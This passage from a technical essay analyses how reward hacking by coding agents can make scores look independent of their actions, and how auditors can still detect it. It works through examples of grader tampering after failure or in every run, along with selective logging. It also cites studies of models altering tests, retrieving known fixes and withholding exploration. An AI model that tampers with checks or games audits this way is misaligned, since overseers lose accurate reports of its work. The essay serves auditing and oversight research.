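Scores just below the maximum are nearly as uninformative. Suppose an agent uses two methods equally often, and one always passes while the other fails twice in a thousand attempts. The correlation between method and score is 0.03. Detecting it reliably takes about 7,800 attempts, and the evidence would be about eight failures, all from the second method.

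Saturation affects the training of language models directly. A common method for problems with checkable answers is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program assigns each a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

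In a group of G independent answers, each with success rate p, the chance that all rewards are equal is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this is under 1 per cent when the model succeeds half the time, 43 per cent when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. As the model gets better at a problem, it can therefore learn less from it in this way.

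*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* introduces a measure of how often this happens, the proportion of training batches with ineffective gradients. In models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics, a high proportion strongly predicted that training would stagnate. The paper's remedy, adding virtual reward samples to uniform groups, reduced the collapse by 58 to 63 per cent compared with ordinary GRPO. These samples can keep training going, but they would not help an auditor, because they aren't rewards that the model's answers earned.

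On problems a model nearly always solves, what it writes still affects whether it succeeds, but ordinary attempts seldom reach the points where a mistake would show this. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems* (2026) has the model continue from the beginnings of failed attempts, where it is more likely to go wrong. Failures then become common enough to learn from, and the rewards vary again. A perfect score also looks the same whether an agent solved every problem or tampered with the grading.

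## How reward hacking can make feedback look unaffected by the agent

A coding agent that tampers with its grader can hold its score near the maximum, the way a thermostat holds a room near 20 °C. The agent's work and its score may then appear almost unrelated in the log, even though both the work and the tampering affect the score.

### Tampering after a failure

Suppose a coding agent has two methods. Method 1 solves 80 per cent of tasks and method 2 solves 40 per cent, and the agent uses each equally often on tasks of the same difficulty. If the agent does not hack the reward, a test at the 5 per cent level needs only about 20 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in success rates.

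Now suppose that whenever a solution fails, the agent tries to alter the grader so that the run counts as a pass, and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The results of 1,000 runs of each method would be as follows.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved | 800 | 400 |
| Failed, but passed through tampering | 190 | 570 |
| Failed despite tampering | 10 | 30 |
| Pass rate | 99% | 97% |
| Share of passes that are false | 19% | 59% |

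The gap between the methods has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 2, and a test now needs about 770 runs per method. Even then, it would depend on about 31 failed runs, 8 from method 1 and 23 from method 2.

If a method solves a share s of tasks and tampering works with probability q, the pass rate is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

so the gap between two methods is the honest gap multiplied by 1 − q.

| How often tampering works | Pass rates | Runs needed per method |
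|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 80% and 40% | about 20 |
| 50% | 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 95% | 99% and 97% | about 770 |
| 99% | 99.8% and 99.4% | about 3,900 |
| 99.9% | 99.98% and 99.94% | about 39,000 |
| Always | 100% and 100% | no number is enough |

When failed tampering becomes ten times rarer, the auditor needs about ten times as many runs. In the earlier example of two cancelling routes, the same improvement in the agent's precision required a hundred times as much data. The increase is smaller here because the random variation in the score shrinks along with the gap. Perfect tampering makes the score constant, which is a case of saturation.

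These figures assume that the agent tampers after every failure. If it tampered after only half, about 55 runs per method would be enough to detect the difference. To hide the difference, the agent has to tamper reliably and after nearly every failure.

An independence test between method and score shows no relationship here. An auditor who relies on it will conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter, although method 1 solves twice as many tasks.

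Training uses the same scores. Once the agent tampers, method 1 scores only 2 points higher than method 2, so even a small bonus for speed could push the agent toward method 2. An agent that switched from method 1 without tampering to method 2 with tampering would raise its pass rate from 80 to 97 per cent while solving half as many tasks.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in training where an automatic check, such as a test suite, supplies the reward. Let p be the pass rate and h the share of passes that are false, so that the agent solves p(1 − h) of its tasks. At any moment in training, this quantity falls if

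p × dh/dt > (1 − h) × dp/dt

The left side is the loss from the growing share of false passes, and the right side is the gain from passing more often.

They also prove that a more detailed training record wouldn't solve the problem, even if it contained every task, every answer, every pass or fail, and all the model's parameters. If the check passes exactly the same answers in a world where every passing answer is correct and in one where some are wrong, training runs identically in both. The records then have the same distribution, so a monitor that uses only the record will raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. The result doesn't cover monitors with outside knowledge of which answers are correct, such as a person who reads an agent's code and recognizes an attempt to alter the grader.

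### The parts of the thermostat

In this example, failure is the disturbance, tampering is the action and the score is the controlled signal. Let F be 1 if the solution fails and T be 1 if tampering turns the failure into a pass, with both 0 otherwise. The score is then

S = 1 − F + T

This has the same form as the equation for the heated room, P = O + D, except that the target is 1 and each failure is a disturbance of −1. The agent's method corresponds to the weather, because it affects how often disturbances occur. Reliable tampering makes the score nearly unrelated to the method, just as a good thermostat makes the indoor temperature nearly unrelated to the weather.

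Suppose the log also records when the agent tampered. Runs with tampering pass 95 per cent of the time, and runs without it always pass, because the agent leaves the grader alone only when its solution works. Preventing tampering would lower the overall pass rate from 98 to 60 per cent. In the log, however, tampering and score have a correlation of −0.17. An auditor could detect this with about 260 runs and easily conclude, wrongly, that tampering slightly lowers the score. Similarly, under proportional control, heating appears in the log to cool the room.

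If the agent tampers after every failed solution and the tampering always works, all runs pass, with or without tampering. An independence test then finds no relationship between tampering and score, which suggests that tampering has no effect. Looking only at failed solutions doesn't help, because there are none without tampering to compare against.

An agent that keeps trying until the run passes is closer to integral control. If a second attempt were independent of the first and just as reliable, the two methods' pass rates would be 99.95 and 99.85 per cent. Detecting that difference would take about 15,700 runs per method.

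There is some evidence that real agents hack mainly to make up for failure. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 hard tasks from large software projects, three times each, in a sealed environment that held no copy of the answers. Nearly all the models searched for the answers anyway. They typically began searching after an honest attempt stalled, and more models tended to search on the harder tasks. These models searched for answers and did not tamper with the grader, but the trigger was the same as in the example.

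Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a closer match in *Countdown-Code*. They gave models arithmetic puzzles and editable code that checked the solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes altered the check when it couldn't find a correct solution.

An agent, like a thermostat, can behave this way without intending to deceive anyone. It only needs a policy that responds to failure with whatever raises the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a benchmark in which 72 per cent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. In these rationales, the model often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

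### Tampering in every run

Reward hacking doesn't always follow a failure to solve the task. In some of the runs that *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts as hacking, the model changed the tests and also produced a correct answer.

Suppose the coding agent tampers in every run, before it knows whether its solution works. If tampering still succeeds 95 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the grader's verdict unchanged, the pass rates are again 99 and 97 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the agent tampers in every run or only after a failure.

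The agent that compensates for failure tampers in 20 per cent of its runs with method 1 and 60 per cent with method 2, while the other agent tampers in every run. Because the second agent's tampering never varies, the independence test that passes is now the one between tampering and score, and it would pass even if tampering determined every score. The auditor might conclude that the agent doesn't affect its grader, or that the grader would award 98 per cent to untouched work.

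The policy lacks full support here because it assigns zero probability to leaving the grader alone. The log therefore has no untampered runs for comparison, and logging more runs from the same policy would not produce any.

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model that came close to this. After training on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 hacked in 96.3 per cent of runs when it always chose its most likely output, and in 85.0 per cent when it sampled at random. In nearly all of the hacked runs, it removed the check. The model may have tampered in some of the remaining runs too, because Khalifa and colleagues count a run as hacking only if it passes without a correct solution.

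Khalifa and colleagues also found that as hacking spread during training, some models stopped improving at the puzzles and others stopped producing correct solutions they had produced earlier.

### Logs that keep only some of the runs

Removing runs from a log can also make the score look independent of the method when it isn't. Suppose the coding agent never tampers, but the developer keeps only the runs that pass. Out of 1,000 runs of each method, 800 from method 1 and 400 from method 2 remain in the log, all with the same score. A test of method against score finds no dependence, and the auditor may conclude that the methods work equally well. An auditor who knew that the agent had used the methods equally often could infer from the number of runs left that method 1 passes twice as often.

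If the agent does tamper, keeping only the attempts that pass removes the honest failures and retains every successful hack. Khalifa and colleagues deliberately followed this common practice, collecting 16,000 puzzle attempts from o4-mini and keeping the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2 per cent of those were hacks. Without first training on these examples, two of the eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Several of the others did so after training on them, including the Qwen model that reached 96 per cent.

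Discarding the runs with tampering is no safer. If the agent tampers after every failure, only the runs it solved remain, so both methods appear to succeed every time.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. The table compares METR's results with those for the coding agent.

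| Treatment of runs with cheating | Method 1 | Method 2 | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 80% | 40% | about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Count as successes | 99% | 97% | over 270 hours |
| Discard | 100% | 100% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR usually counts such attempts as failures. This gives the right answer for the coding agent because the agent tampers only after failing. If an agent tampered in every run, the same rule would give both methods a success rate of zero, however many tasks they solved. METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust.

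Selection can also happen while an agent is still working on a task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build whole programs against tests the agents could see, then graded the programs on hidden tests that combined the same features. On one task, an agent produced a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. In the same run, it produced a fake compiler that looked up stored answers and passed 97 per cent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program did best on the visible tests, so it chose the fake, and an auditor who saw only final submissions would not see the real compiler.

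### How often current models hack rewards

Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on what opportunities a model has and on what the researchers count as a hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the opportunities themselves, so a program could detect each use and they didn't have to judge transcripts. They gave 12 models a set of text games and access to a mock file system. Depending on the game, the files contained a hidden solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or alter.

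Each model played five runs of every game, with three consecutive games per run, and a run counted as hacked if the model used a planted opportunity at least once. On average, models hacked 17.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the planted bugs in 34.8 per cent of runs but altered an opponent's instructions in only 3.8 per cent. The rates for individual models are rough, since each model's rate for planted bugs is based on about 25 runs. Roth and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

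In further experiments with five of the models, hacking generally increased with the difficulty of the game, as one would expect if models hack to make up for failure. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a test of three models over ten consecutive games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. An agent that at first tampers only after failures could therefore end up tampering in nearly every run.

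Roth and colleagues also report a "hack-free win rate", the share of games a model wins when it doesn't hack. If models hack more in hard games, the remaining games will tend to be easier, so this figure probably overstates how well the models would do if they couldn't hack.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark built from real software bugs. An auditing agent judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply when Jain sealed off the project history and restricted internet access.

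Gui found almost no such behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. The only cases found were searches of installed software packages on one task, which Gui considers ordinary engineering for that task. Gui's tasks, software and definition of cheating all differed from Jain's, and Gui counted routine browsing of the project history as honest. The two results cover one model in two environments, and neither gives a general rate of cheating for the model.

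According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. Rogero also finds conflicting results across studies on whether more capable models hack more often.

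An overall rate near 17 per cent would usually be too low to hide a difference as large as that between the coding agent's two methods. The risk is greater where a model struggles, because it fails more often there and is more likely to hack when it fails.

### The closest experimental evidence

No one appears to have published an experiment showing that an agent's reward hacking misled an independence test. The claim that it can do so follows from the mechanisms.

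The SpecBench results come closest to showing this effect. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. All the models had nearly the same average score on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. Someone who judged the programs only by their visible scores would have found little relation between a model's capability and the quality of its programs.

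The gap between visible and hidden scores also grew with program size. For the worst tenth of results, it widened by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

But Zhao and colleagues did not run a formal independence test, and they compared different models instead of different actions by one agent. They also found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information that combined queries require. The agents left the graders unchanged, so these results show that a score can fail to reflect differences in quality even when the grading standard is uninfluenceable.

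*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar pattern during training. Models learned to repair faulty code under several training methods, with a reward based only on visible tests. Under every method, the pass rate on those tests quickly approached 100 per cent, while accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 per cent.

### When reward hacking stays visible

Much reward hacking leaves a strong statistical dependence between the exploited feature and the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes learned reward models that give higher scores for features such as answer length or text style, which only tend to accompany the answers people prefer. Rogero recounts a case from 2026 in which OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the trained models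 began mentioning them constantly. An independence test comparing reward with answer length or goblin mentions would easily detect the dependence, provided some answers were short or didn't mention goblins.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus a bonus for padding, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the model pads at random and the bonus has a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation between padding and score is 0.45. An auditor needs only about 40 answers to detect it.

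Independence tests are likely to reveal a hack when these conditions hold:

- The agent sometimes uses the exploit and sometimes doesn't, in otherwise similar cases.
- The agent's use of it doesn't depend on how badly the run would otherwise score.
- The score has room to rise and fall.
- The exploit pushes the score in the same direction throughout the data, unlike the inversion in Armstrong and colleagues' chess game.
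- The log keeps runs whatever their score, and whether or not the agent used the exploit.

The agent that tampers after failures violates the first two conditions, and also the third when its tampering is reliable. The agent that always tampers violates the first condition, and a log containing only passing runs violates the last condition.

A learned preference for length can also be hidden. Suppose the model keeps its random padding but also pads weak answers more, adding half a point to the score for every point that quality falls below average, and pads good answers less at the same rate. The correlation between padding and score is then exactly zero, although more padding still raises the score. With this much random padding, the balance doesn't have to be precise. If the model makes up anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent of the shortfall, the correlation is at most 0.02, which takes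 about 20,000 answers or more to detect.

Training can have the same effect without any compensation, as in the earlier example of an action with a best value. If the reward model favours longer answers only up to some length, the reward's dependence on length is easiest to find early in training, before the average answer reaches that length.

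## Randomizing or blocking the agent's actions

An independence test can reveal a hack if the agent uses it in some runs and not in others, for reasons unrelated to how each run is going. Optimizing agents rarely vary their behavior this way on their own, but an auditor who can override their actions can toss a coin to decide whether the hack is used in each run.

In the heated room, the covariance of the heater's output O and the temperature P is Var(O) + Cov(O, D), and integral control makes the second term equal to −Var(O). If a random number generator replaces the thermostat, the output no longer depends on the weather, so Cov(O, D) is zero and the covariance of output and temperature is Var(O). The auditor can also leave the thermostat on, add a small random amount to its output at each step, and compare that amount with the temperature afterwards. The weather doesn't affect the random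 amount, so a lasting relation between that amount and the temperature can only come from the heater.

### Why the coin should come from outside

When an agent randomizes its own choices, the auditor learns less than when the randomization is imposed from outside, even if the agent gives every action some chance of being chosen in every situation. Suppose half of a coding agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the log doesn't record which. A careful method passes 20 percentage points more often than a quick one on both kinds of task. The agent can tell the tasks apart, and it uses the careful method on 90 per cent of hard tasks and 10 per cent of easy ones.

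| Pass rate | Quick method | Careful method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy tasks | 75% | 95% |
| Hard tasks | 50% | 70% |
| All tasks, if the agent chooses the method | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| All tasks, if a coin chooses the method | 62.5% | 82.5% |

When the agent chooses the method, it uses the careful one on most of the hard tasks, and their difficulty lowers that method's pass rate by exactly as much as the method raises it. Assigning methods by coin flip gives each the same mix of tasks, and about 75 runs per method are then enough to detect the difference in pass rates.

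An auditor could also detect the effect by recording each task's difficulty, because the agent uses both methods on both kinds of task. Full support therefore helps an auditor who can see everything the agent responds to.

### When one policy is enough

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) prove a general version of this in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. They study robots that can affect an object only in some situations. For example, a robot arm can push a block only when it is close enough to touch it. For each state s, they ask whether the agent's action A affects S′ⱼ, the next value of one part of the state, such as the block's position.

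Their first proposition is that, for a given policy, the causal graph for state s has an arrow from A to S′ⱼ exactly when the two are dependent among cases with that state. The second extends the answer from one policy to others:

- If A and S′ⱼ are dependent in state s under any one policy, they are dependent under every policy with full support.
- If they are independent in state s under one policy with full support, they are independent under every policy, and the agent has no control over S′ⱼ in that state.

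The proof works because the environment alone determines P(S′ⱼ | s, a), the probabilities of the next value after each action, while the policy only determines how often each action occurs. A policy with full support takes every action, so if it shows no dependence between the action and the next value, all actions lead to the same probabilities and no other policy can create a dependence.

An auditor who meets these conditions can infer from an independence that an influence is missing, without separately assuming faithfulness. Seitzer and colleagues build the graph for each state by removing every arrow that the probabilities don't require, which is the minimality principle. The conclusion applies to one step and one part of the state at a time, and it holds only if the parts don't affect each other within a step.

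To measure the strength of the influence, they use conditional mutual information:

Cʲ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

The measure is the average, over actions, of how far the probabilities of S′ⱼ after one action differ from their average over all actions. It is zero exactly when the agent has no control over S′ⱼ. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can show whether the measure is zero, so the paper uses uniformly random actions. For a coding agent choosing between two methods, one that solves 80 per cent of tasks and one that solves 40 per cent, the measure would be 0.12 bits.

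In practice, a neural network learns to predict S′ⱼ from the state and action, and the measure compares its predictions for 64 random actions. In 2021 this worked well in two simulated tasks, sliding an object along a line and picking one up with a robot arm. The chance that a state with real influence scored higher than a state without it was 1.00 in the first task and 0.97 in the second. Checking whether the agent was physically touching the object gave 0.89 and 0.79. A rival method based on a transformer's attention weights gave 0.42 and 0.46, no better than guessing. *CAIMAN* (2025) later used the measure to guide robots that move around and handle objects.

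The propositions require the auditor to observe the full state. The estimates also require training data that include the actions the random policy would take, because otherwise the network has to extrapolate their effects. Even suitable data may not be enough, since Seitzer and colleagues report that deep networks sometimes had difficulty learning how actions affect objects. These requirements are hard to meet for a coding agent, because its state includes every file and all the text it has read, so the same state almost never recurs. An auditor can get around this by saving a snapshot of the run and restarting from it many times with different actions, which is much easier with software than with a robot.

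A method that overrides an agent's actions can still require an assumption like faithfulness. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a method that overrides an agent's actions and records which of its observations respond. The method assumes that every causal path from an action to an observation produces a shift that the test can detect. The birth control pill would violate this assumption if its two effects on thrombosis cancelled each other out.

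### Identifying a system while its controller runs

Control engineers have worked on a similar problem for at least half a century. They often need to know how a system responds to its input but can't turn off the controller that sets the input, because doing so would be unsafe or too expensive. They call this task closed-loop identification. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions under which identification is possible with a fixed, noise-free linear controller and no outside signal.

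Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives an example of how it can fail. With numbers filled in, the system is

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.5u(t) + noise

where y is the signal and u is the action. The controller sets u(t) = −f × y(t), where f is a fixed number. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5f) × y(t) + noise

With f = 1, each value of the signal is 0.4 times the previous one, plus noise. An analyst who doesn't know the coefficients can learn only this combined figure. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5 would produce it, but so would 1.4 and 1, or 0.4 and 0, and in the last case the action has no effect. More data would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

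Now suppose the controller switches to f = 1.4 for a while, which changes the combined coefficient to 0.2. Writing a for the first coefficient and b for the second, the analyst has two equations:

a − b = 0.4

a − 1.4b = 0.2

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Two different settings always give a unique solution, provided the system itself stays the same.

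The settings also have to differ enough to give a precise estimate of b. With 1,000 steps at each setting, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. If the settings were instead 1 and 1.04, the standard error would be about 1, twice the size of the effect.

The other remedy is an external signal. Suppose the analyst keeps f = 1 and adds to the action, at each step, a random number whose standard deviation is half that of the system's noise. Over the same 2,000 steps, the standard error of b is about 0.045, and the variance of the feedback signal rises by only 6 per cent. An analyst who can't change the action can sometimes disturb the feedback signal instead.

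Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that a probing signal like this is always sufficient for a broad class of linear systems, as long as it is varied enough, and they state how varied it has to be. An independent coin toss at each step is varied enough. The probing signal also disturbs the system's output, so they choose each of its values to keep the disturbance within limits set by the user.

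They also show that no probing is necessary if the controller is complex or slow enough compared with the system. In the example, a controller that responded to the previous reading instead of the current one would give y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) − 0.5f × y(t−1) + noise. The two coefficients then apply to different readings, so an analyst who knows f can estimate both.

Even after adding a random signal, an analyst can be misled by comparing the total action with the output, because the action is partly the controller's response to disturbances. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) has students apply spectral analysis, a standard method, to data from a system under feedback. The estimate contains a false peak with narrow error bars. In one remedy from the exercises, the student first estimates how the outside signal moves the action, then uses only the part of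 the action moved by that signal to explain the output.

Good control makes a system harder to identify. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, calls a change to a system invisible if, under the optimal controller, the system behaves the same with and without it. Such a change can still matter, because it may call for a different controller. In the example, if the action did nothing, the best policy would be not to use it. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) likewise describes how a near-optimal policy can hide the parameters that matter for control. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) connects the problem to the trade-off in reinforcement learning between exploring and exploiting what one already knows.

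An auditor who has logs from only one fixed policy is in the same position as the analyst with f = 1. Logs from several policies, such as versions of the agent saved at different points in training, would help if the tasks and the grader stayed the same. Adding randomness from outside is usually better because the auditor then knows exactly what differed between runs.

### Later actions can undo the perturbation

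In the example with f = 1, suppose the auditor raises the action by one unit at a single step. The signal is 0.5 higher at the next step, 0.2 higher at the one after, and only 0.005 higher after six steps, because the controller keeps correcting the deviation. If the auditor also held the later actions at the values they would have had without the increase, the signal would still be about 0.3 higher after six steps. An auditor who measures the result late in a run therefore has to freeze or randomize the later actions too.

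The same thing can happen to an auditor who assigns a coding agent's method at random. If the agent tampers with the grader after each failure and usually succeeds, the pass rates are still 99 and 97 per cent. To see how much better one method is, the auditor must also block the tampering. Without blocking, the test correctly measures only how much the method affects the score when the agent is free to make up for failures by tampering.

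Research on the written reasoning of language models has run into this problem repeatedly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model rewrite the rest 100 times. The model often restated the missing idea later. By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important.

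They then considered only the reruns in which the idea never came back. Sentences that set out a plan now had a larger effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. Selecting reruns this way could bias the results, because reruns in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways.

A weak effect can therefore mean that the model recovered. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced single steps with corrupted ones, let the model continue, and interpreted the results this way. Freezing the other steps doesn't always solve the problem. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could still reach the right answer when an important step was removed and the rest were left intact, because other steps contained the same information.

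Freezing can also create situations that make no sense. If a coding agent's first edit changes but its later edits stay as recorded, they may refer to functions that no longer exist. The run then fails for a reason that has little to do with the first edit.

### Small perturbations around an optimum

Small changes to an optimal action have no first-order effect on the reward, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill hardly changes one's height. Liu gives an exact version of this for linear systems with quadratic costs. A policy's expected extra cost over the best policy is a weighted sum of the squared differences between its actions and the optimal ones, so halving every difference cuts the extra cost to a quarter.

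An agent with the earlier reward, R = −(A − 3)² plus outside noise with a variance of 1, has learned to choose A = 3. An auditor shifts the action in half the runs and compares the average rewards with and without the shift.

| Size of shift | Loss of reward | Runs needed with the shift, and again without |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 157,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | about 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 250 |
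| 1 | 1 | about 16 |

Halving the shift multiplies the number of runs needed by 16. If the shifts go both up and down, the auditor again has to compare the reward with the square of the shift instead of the shift.

Larger shifts are easier to detect, but they may put the agent in situations it would never reach by itself. Macar and colleagues found a similar problem when they inserted sentences into the models' reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11 per cent of sentences the model had produced at that point.

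### Perturbing trained policies

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of this approach on trained agents. They added a small random shift to each action a policy chose and measured the effect on total reward. They then fitted a simplified causal model to find which shifts and which patterns of states and actions best explained the differences in reward.

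They chose the size of the shifts by increasing it until performance began to fall noticeably. This is a sensible compromise, since smaller shifts would have little effect on reward and larger ones would change the behaviour they wanted to explain.

One task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Each episode lasted 200 steps. The shifts occurred only in the first 75 steps, and only the reward from later steps counted. The policy could therefore correct for the shifts, and the results show the effects it failed to correct.

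According to the fitted model, pushing more in the negative direction would raise the reward for one policy. This was because the policy often failed to balance the pendulum at the top, as recordings of the episodes showed. It let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then swung it through a full turn to recover. Small shifts in one direction can improve the average reward only if a policy isn't optimal, so the method is better at finding an agent's mistakes than at showing the influence of actions it has already perfected.

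Another pendulum policy did better when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. In a second task, a simulated robot arm returned table tennis balls. The arm earned high rewards when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and low rewards when it swung forward too early. It also did worse with balls that travelled toward the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this. The finding about the balls is observational, because Kekić and colleagues perturbed only the robot's actions.

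Each policy ran for 100 episodes under each of 100,000 different sets of shifts, or ten million episodes in all. Collecting the data took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. That is feasible in a simulator, but a coding agent that needs an hour per task could not run ten million episodes. An auditor of such an agent would have to test a few large changes chosen in advance.

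### Hidden states and withheld randomness

Randomizing the agent's action from outside stops a hidden state from influencing the action, but the action's effect can still depend on that state. Suppose a careful method adds 20 percentage points to the pass rate on hard tasks but takes so long that it loses 20 points on easy ones. If half the tasks are hard and half are easy, choosing the method by coin toss gives both methods the same overall pass rate, even though the choice matters on both kinds of task. The auditor can find the effect by recording each task's difficulty and comparing the methods separately on hard and easy tasks, just as recording the coin in Armstrong and colleagues' chess game reveals the agent's influence.

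Some audits rely on the agent's own exploration to vary its actions. This is risky because a language model can withhold the exploration that its training depends on, as Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploration Hacking*.

### Rerunning tasks without access to the grader

Blocking an action is the simplest way to override it. The auditor runs the same tasks twice, once as usual and once with the agent's access to the grader blocked, and compares the scores. The comparison works even if the agent tampers in every normal run, because the blocked runs supply the untampered cases missing from its log.

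The earlier coding agent, which tampers after failures, passes 98 per cent of its runs with access and 60 per cent without. An auditor could detect this difference with about 14 runs of each kind. If tampering were rare and raised the pass rate only from 80 to 82 per cent, the auditor would need about 6,000 runs of each kind, though comparing results task by task could reduce the number.

The comparison estimates the total effect of access on the score, which can be smaller or larger than the number of false passes. It can be smaller because an agent that can't tamper may put more effort into the task. Suppose the coding agent, once blocked, always used its better method and passed 80 per cent of its runs. The score would fall by only 18 points, although 38 of every 100 runs with access were false passes. The effect can be larger because an agent without access to the tests can't use them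 to find its mistakes, as honest programmers do.

One way to separate cheating from honest use of the tests is to include tasks that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the task description. Any pass on these tasks requires cheating, so a drop in passes means that cheating fell. On tasks drawn from real software projects, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

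Giving the agent read-only access to the tests was a middle ground that restored honest performance. It was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code that recognized particular tests and returned the expected answers. Comparing full and read-only access would miss that kind of cheating, because the agent can do it in both conditions.

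Another option is to hide only part of the grader. *EvilGenie* (2025) holds back a random 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and doesn't tell the agent about them. A solution that only stores the answers to the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones. The agent can still run the visible tests to find its mistakes, so its honest work should suffer less than if the whole grader were hidden.

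Blocking access can also make tasks harder for uninteresting reasons. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends giving agents unrestricted permissions, so that they don't waste time working around restrictions, and making sure there is nothing to exploit. For example, the test files can stay outside the agent's workspace until just before grading. This design also seems better for an audit, since an agent that finds a locked file may behave differently from one that never sees it.

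The two conditions should differ only in access, so their instructions should be identical. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on one set of impossible tasks. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85 per cent of tasks under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent and o3 on 33 per cent. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks, so an auditor who looked only at those would not have noticed how much the wording affected cheating.

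Recent models are also sensitive to such details. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of impossible tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions, warning that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, reduced the number of tasks on which it cheated from 22 to 8 out of the same 60. If an auditor blocked access to the grader and also announced the audit, the scores might fall even if the block had no effect.

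## Checks that leave the agent running as it is

An auditor often can't randomize an agent's actions or cut off its access to the grader, and an agent that notices such a change may behave differently. The auditor can still disturb the agent's surroundings, take readings more often, or measure other variables. These checks don't change the agent's policy, so the auditor sees what the agent does under it.

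### Disturbing the signal

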